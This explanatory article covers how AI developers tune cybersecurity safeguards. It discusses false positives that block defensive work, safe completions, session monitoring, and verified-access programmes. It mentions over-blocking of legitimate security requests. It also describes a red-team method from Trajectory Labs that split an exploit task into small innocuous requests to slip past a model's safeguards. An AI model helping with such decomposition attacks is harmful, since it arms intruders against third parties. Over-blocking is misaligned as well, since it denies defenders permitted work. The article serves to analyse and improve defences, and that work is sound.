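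To measure this, Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of them each filter would block. Real traffic is a better test than invented requests, but this sample leaves out programmers who had already given up on Claude for security work, and their requests may be the ones a filter most often misclassifies. The result also depends on the language model's labels, and that model had to classify the same ambiguous requests as the filters.

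An outside test is consistent with this. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, running each task three times. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, tying with Opus 5 for first place, and they remarked that it "does security work now".

Blocking fewer requests would not be worthwhile if it made attacks easier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged all the examples of harmful cyber activity, and the model resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The automated attacker test is more useful evidence because the attacker adapts to each block, while a perfect score on a fixed set of examples mainly shows that the set has become too easy. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's.

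### Alternatives to a stricter filter

A developer can also train the model to limit the detail in its answers, so that fewer requests need to be blocked outright. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. During training, OpenAI rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while leaving out dangerous detail, instead of teaching it to either answer or refuse each request. OpenAI reported that this made the model safer on dual-use questions than refusal training did, and that the remaining mistakes were less severe.

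The approach suits explanations better than code. A model can explain how buffer overflows happen without discussing any particular program, but a patch must include specific details to work, and those details show where the flaw was. The model could supply the repair without any test that triggers the flaw, in which case it would have withheld the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Defenders would then have to write their own tests to check whether the repair worked.

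Models also don't reliably omit the right details, so a partial refusal can still give the user most of what they wanted. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on questions about illegal drugs, the model sometimes refused the specific request and then gave closely related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still marked them down.

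Monitoring whole sessions addresses a different weakness, which is that a single request to fix a file gives little evidence of its purpose. The purpose is much clearer when someone repairs a file, asks how to trigger the old flaw and then asks about a stranger's server. Anthropic gives long tasks extra weight when training its classifiers because it believes such tasks make widespread abuse possible. Monitoring the whole session could also help innocent programmers, since a strange request may make sense in the context of the rest of their project.

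The September tests by Trajectory Labs show a limit of this approach. The testers split their tasks into small requests for things such as fixes, tests and explanations, without revealing the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1. When they did state the aim, the safeguards blocked the request. A monitor that covers only Fable 5.1 also misses the work of the weaker model that the testers used to complete their exploits, and the work it does cover closely resembles software maintenance.

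Session monitoring also requires the developer to keep or process customers' code, which many businesses don't want. In September, Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers. According to Axios, the company says these can protect data as well as keeping none would, while still allowing it to act against misuse. A longer record may also make defenders look more suspicious, because a professional who tests a client's network with permission goes through much the same stages as an intruder.

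Verified access avoids this problem by checking the person or organisation in advance, so the filter no longer has to infer who they are from a few lines of code. In September, Anthropic recommended Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program for security work that Fable 5.1 would block. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through the programme.

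Anthropic also lets customers use its stronger model, Mythos 5.1, for one defensive task without giving them open-ended access to it. Its product Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. The product has run on Mythos 5.1 since September and is available to every business on the Claude Enterprise plan.

Moussouris expects that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Much of the world's software depends on small companies and volunteer open-source maintainers, who may have no security staff to put forward and no enterprise contract. They remain on the public model and get most of its false positives.

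Verification also has risks. A criminal can steal an approved account, or an employee can misuse one, and an identity check doesn't establish that someone has permission to test a particular computer. The more defenders a programme admits, the more accounts there are to steal, and each gives access to a model with fewer filters.
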